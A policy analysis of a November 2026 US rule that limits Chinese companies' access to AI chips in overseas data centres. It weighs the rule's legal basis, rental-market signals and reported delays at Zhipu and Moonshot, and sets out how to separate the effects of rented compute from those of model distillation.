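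Looser US export controls in 2026 had little visible effect on chip supply. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of licences for certain chips bound for China. But Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200, and in August Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Standard. Newly legal imports therefore probably contributed little to the models Chinese developers released that summer.

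### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Its stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies without waiting for public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the site gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

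A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

which most accounts round to 750. With the newer B200, it is about 333 chips.

The limit, equivalent to 758 H100s, is very low by the standards of frontier training. With that many chips, training DeepSeek-V3, a small run for a leading model, would take about five months, and pretraining Kimi K3 would take more than two and a half years. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia are about seven times the limit, and the cluster ByteDance planned in Malaysia is more than 100 times the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the new limit without a licence, according to WilmerHale's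 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), Garcia Herrero judges the limit low enough that almost any AI data centre would exceed it.

The rule also blocks several ways around the limit. An operator can't divide a large rental between sites that it runs as one system, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Renting through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia doesn't avoid the rule, which applies based on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If a data centre cannot or will not adequately identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the forbidden use. The rule also covers a non-Chinese company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

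The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. A data centre that starts using them for Chinese customers above the limit needs permission for the change (The National Law Review, 2026). WilmerHale found no exception for American companies' data centres abroad, so the rule should apply to Oracle's cluster in Johor.

The rule makes an exception for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, allowing rentals above the limit if the supplier reports them to BIS. ByteDance might therefore be able to keep using chips abroad to choose videos for its users, but it could not use the exception to train a language model.

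It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, according to AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026). If it applies to each customer, one site could serve ten Chinese companies with 750 H100s each. That would help them run models and small experiments, but none would have a cluster large enough to train a flagship model.

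The rule separately requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The licence requirement restricts new capacity in South-east Asia, the region that Chinese companies use most. The investment bank Natixis estimates that the region hosts about two-thirds of the compute that China rents abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. Natixis puts rented compute at 23% of China's total, so the region would supply about 15% of that total.

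Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence. AnJie Broad points out that they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS will consider each case separately, so some services may continue after that date.

### The dispute over legal authority

For nearly twenty years, BIS held that selling cloud computing power was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Export law covers the movement of chips, software and technology, and a cloud provider sends the customer none of these.

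The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not voted on it. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the additional authority. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS can impose every part of the new rule unless the bill becomes law.

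The rule is meant to avoid this problem by regulating the chips and what their owners do with them. BIS treats a change from permitted to forbidden use as a "transfer" of the chip, even if the chip never moves. This reasoning does not work for chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. Chinese companies can still rent those chips, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The Remote Access Security Act would cover these chips.

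BIS claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited a Chinese company from remotely renting more than half of a data centre's computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules the idea that the ban had existed all along without companies noticing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. The 50% threshold may explain why Nvidia was reportedly telling cloud companies to sell no more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese customers.

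This argument affects how quickly the rule works. BIS is urging companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves, and AnJie Broad puts the maximum civil penalty at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. An operator with a large Chinese contract may end it well before February, but one that expects the courts to reject the rule has a reason to wait.

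Congress could settle the question. Several lawmakers want to attach chip-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard.

### Early signs in the rental market

Chinese companies had some warning. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that the administration might share its plans with industry as early as September. Demand for reservations rose in November, after a scandal that linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former executive of Megaspeed. American authorities had reportedly concluded that the former executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies.

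Companies feared that the scandal would lead to tighter rules. Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a republished Reuters article of 12 November, reported that some had contacted data centre operators to reserve capacity. A major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in overseas chips, and smaller developers were considering it too. Traders inside China began stockpiling restricted chips.

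The rush is good evidence that Chinese companies value rented chips, but it makes the rule's effects harder to measure. A company that expects to lose access to rented chips will try to finish large training runs early, so its next model may arrive on time even if that model depended on them.

After the announcement, the region had too many chips and too few permitted customers. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks rental prices, told Bloomberg that Asian operators were trying to sell spare capacity to American buyers. The rental price of a B300 chip on his index fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

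The 7% drop is a weak sign. According to Jain, prices were already falling in October, before the scandal or the rule. After the drop, a B300 still cost far more than the $4.55 an hour it had cost a year earlier. Jain did not name the sellers, and his company earns its money from the trade in computing power. Some of the spare capacity may be new chips that Chinese companies had planned to rent, in which case no training run has lost its hardware.

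Supplies of new chips have also slowed. Nvidia told partners in South-east Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool* (2026). Natixis also mentions a frozen $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware. It cites a cost model in which a B200 cluster bought mostly with debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. Operators with loans to repay therefore cannot leave chips idle for long while they wait for a licence.

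### The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

On 26 November, Reuters reported the first signs of trouble at the developers themselves, in an article The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. According to the article, Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.3. One source said American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. Zhipu had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

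Moonshot expects a larger effect. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that if it lost all its overseas compute, the usual six months between major releases could become 12 months or more, and that capacity in China could not make up the difference. The source estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. The Information has also reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

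Moonshot's forecast can be used to estimate roughly what share of its compute it rents. If a new flagship takes a fixed amount of compute, doubling the time between flagships means that Moonshot would lose half its compute. By the two calculations used earlier to convert lost compute into delay, a six-month delay corresponds to losing about 42% if only better methods can make up the loss, and about 72% if the remaining compute keeps growing at the usual pace. All three shares are well above the roughly one-fifth that China as a whole rents.

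But a K4 release in mid-2027 would not necessarily be late, because Moonshot also took a year to go from K2 in July 2025 to K3 in July 2026. It released K2.5 in between, in January 2026, so a first half of 2027 without any major release would be a better sign of delay.

Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to a report by The Information cited by Reuters. At $7.19 per chip per hour, that money would have rented about 2,400 B300s for a year. If K3 trained on 35 trillion tokens, the deal would have supplied more than twice the computing time needed to pretrain it.

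### Why these reports do not yet isolate the effect of renting

The new rule can't have caused Zhipu to miss its November date. It took effect on 19 November, when a 3-trillion-parameter model due that month should already have been far into training, and existing rentals could continue afterwards. Tom's Hardware attributes the changed schedule to reduced access to chips, but the Reuters article gives distillation as a reason for the existing delay and the chip rule as a reason for a possible further delay.

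Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast that assumes it loses all overseas access, which has not happened yet. The delay should be shorter if its operators get licences or if it keeps some of its chips in other ways.

The claims come from a few anonymous people, and the estimate for Moonshot's release interval apparently comes from one. A developer whose model is late may want to blame American rules, and supporters of those rules have as much reason to repeat the claim. But shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell by at least 7% on 12 November on fears of tighter restrictions, so an insider who wanted only to protect Zhipu would have had little reason to talk about delays.

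Distillation is the most important complication, because American developers began to block it more effectively shortly before BIS restricted renting. One source told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. If K4 is late, the cause could be the safeguards, the rental restriction or both.

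Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that timing could help distinguish the effects of safeguards against distillation from those of limits on renting computing power. He expects the safeguards to have an effect first, because developers use other models' answers mainly in post-training, which produces the updates between flagship models. Limits on renting should mainly affect the large pretraining runs that flagships need, so their effect should come later.

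The evidence so far only partly fits his distinction. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is based on its existing 750-billion-parameter model, so the safeguards had not stopped it from releasing updates. The delayed model is the flagship. A flagship needs post-training as well as pretraining, so a shortage of good training examples can delay it even when the chips are available.

### Comparing developers

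Comparing companies should be a better test than measuring the national gap. Losing all rented chips might at first widen that gap by only one or two months, which a single good release could hide. The delay should be easier to see at a company that rents most of its training compute.

The consultant Paul Triolo considers Moonshot and Alibaba more exposed to changes in chip access than developers that train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. But Anthropic has accused both companies of large-scale distillation, so delays at these two alone would not show whether their earlier gains came from rented computing power or from distillation.

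Comparing ByteDance with DeepSeek is more useful for separating the effects of rented compute and distillation. ByteDance rents heavily abroad but has ruled out distillation. DeepSeek has no reported overseas rentals, but Tom's Hardware reports that it is struggling because American developers now hide their models' reasoning. If ByteDance falls further behind after February while DeepSeek keeps pace, rented compute is the more likely explanation. The opposite result would point to distillation.

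Even this comparison is imperfect. ByteDance can afford expensive replacements for its rented chips, and its founder says it had already lost ground before the rule because it decided against distillation. DeepSeek is moving work to Huawei chips, which could itself cause delays. With so few companies to compare, one failed training run could also look like the effect of a policy.

### What each explanation predicts for 2027

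The table sets out what should happen if each explanation accounts for most of China's recent progress and the American restrictions hold.

| Main cause of progress | Releases in 2027 | Other evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Rented overseas compute | Late or weaker flagships from Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance, with smaller effects at DeepSeek and Meituan | Flagships that use little more training compute than those of 2026 |
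| Domestic chips | Little change, except at developers new to Huawei's software | Leading models with no traces of Nvidia hardware |
| American chips held in China | Little change at first, then a slowdown as the chips age | Traces of Nvidia hardware and no large rentals abroad |
| Better methods | Little change | Higher scores without much more training compute |
| Distillation | Slower updates at most developers, starting before February, with ByteDance least affected | Recovery when developers find new ways to collect answers |

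The effect of losing rented compute should appear some months after 17 February. K3's pretraining would take about 37 days on 20,000 Hopper chips, so a developer with such a cluster abroad could have finished a similar run between 19 November and the deadline, then done the post-training on chips in China. Flagships released in the first half of 2027 may still depend heavily on rented chips, so those released in the second half will be a better test of how much the rented compute mattered.

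A larger model would be harder to finish in time. Pretraining compute rose an estimated sevenfold from K2 to K3, and another sevenfold increase would take the same 20,000 Hoppers more than eight months. Developers that want to keep scaling at that rate should be limited by the restrictions sooner than those improving models of the current size.

### How substitutes would blur the result

A punctual K4 would not prove that Moonshot never needed its rented chips, because the company might have replaced them.

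Moonshot is already trying harder to rent in Europe, according to Reuters. Shipments there do not need the additional licences required for five countries, but the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies, so a large European cluster would also need a licence. Natixis thinks ByteDance's data centres in Finland may fall under the rule, and says deals in Japan are under review. Data centres inside the United States remain open to Chinese customers for now. If Moonshot trained K4 in one of them and released it on time, that would still be evidence that rented compute matters, even though the rule had closed the route through South-east Asia.

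Smuggling would be harder to detect. The new restrictions leave operators in South-east Asia with chips, debts and fewer customers, which may tempt some to sell hardware to smugglers. Nvidia plans to make certain foreign cloud companies use technology that tracks where its chips are, according to The Standard. A sharp increase in the price of smuggled chips after February would suggest that developers were using them to replace rented ones.

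Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, although Huawei cannot make enough chips even for its existing customers. DePue's hardware traces could help show whether a developer that publishes its weights had switched to Chinese chips, but not whether the Blackwells it used were smuggled into China or rented in Europe.

Licences could weaken the test more than any of these substitutes. If BIS allows the largest existing clusters to keep operating, the developers that use them will keep most of their current compute and mainly lose the chance to expand. Their 2027 models would then show what happens when rented compute stops growing, and the effect of losing it altogether would remain unknown.
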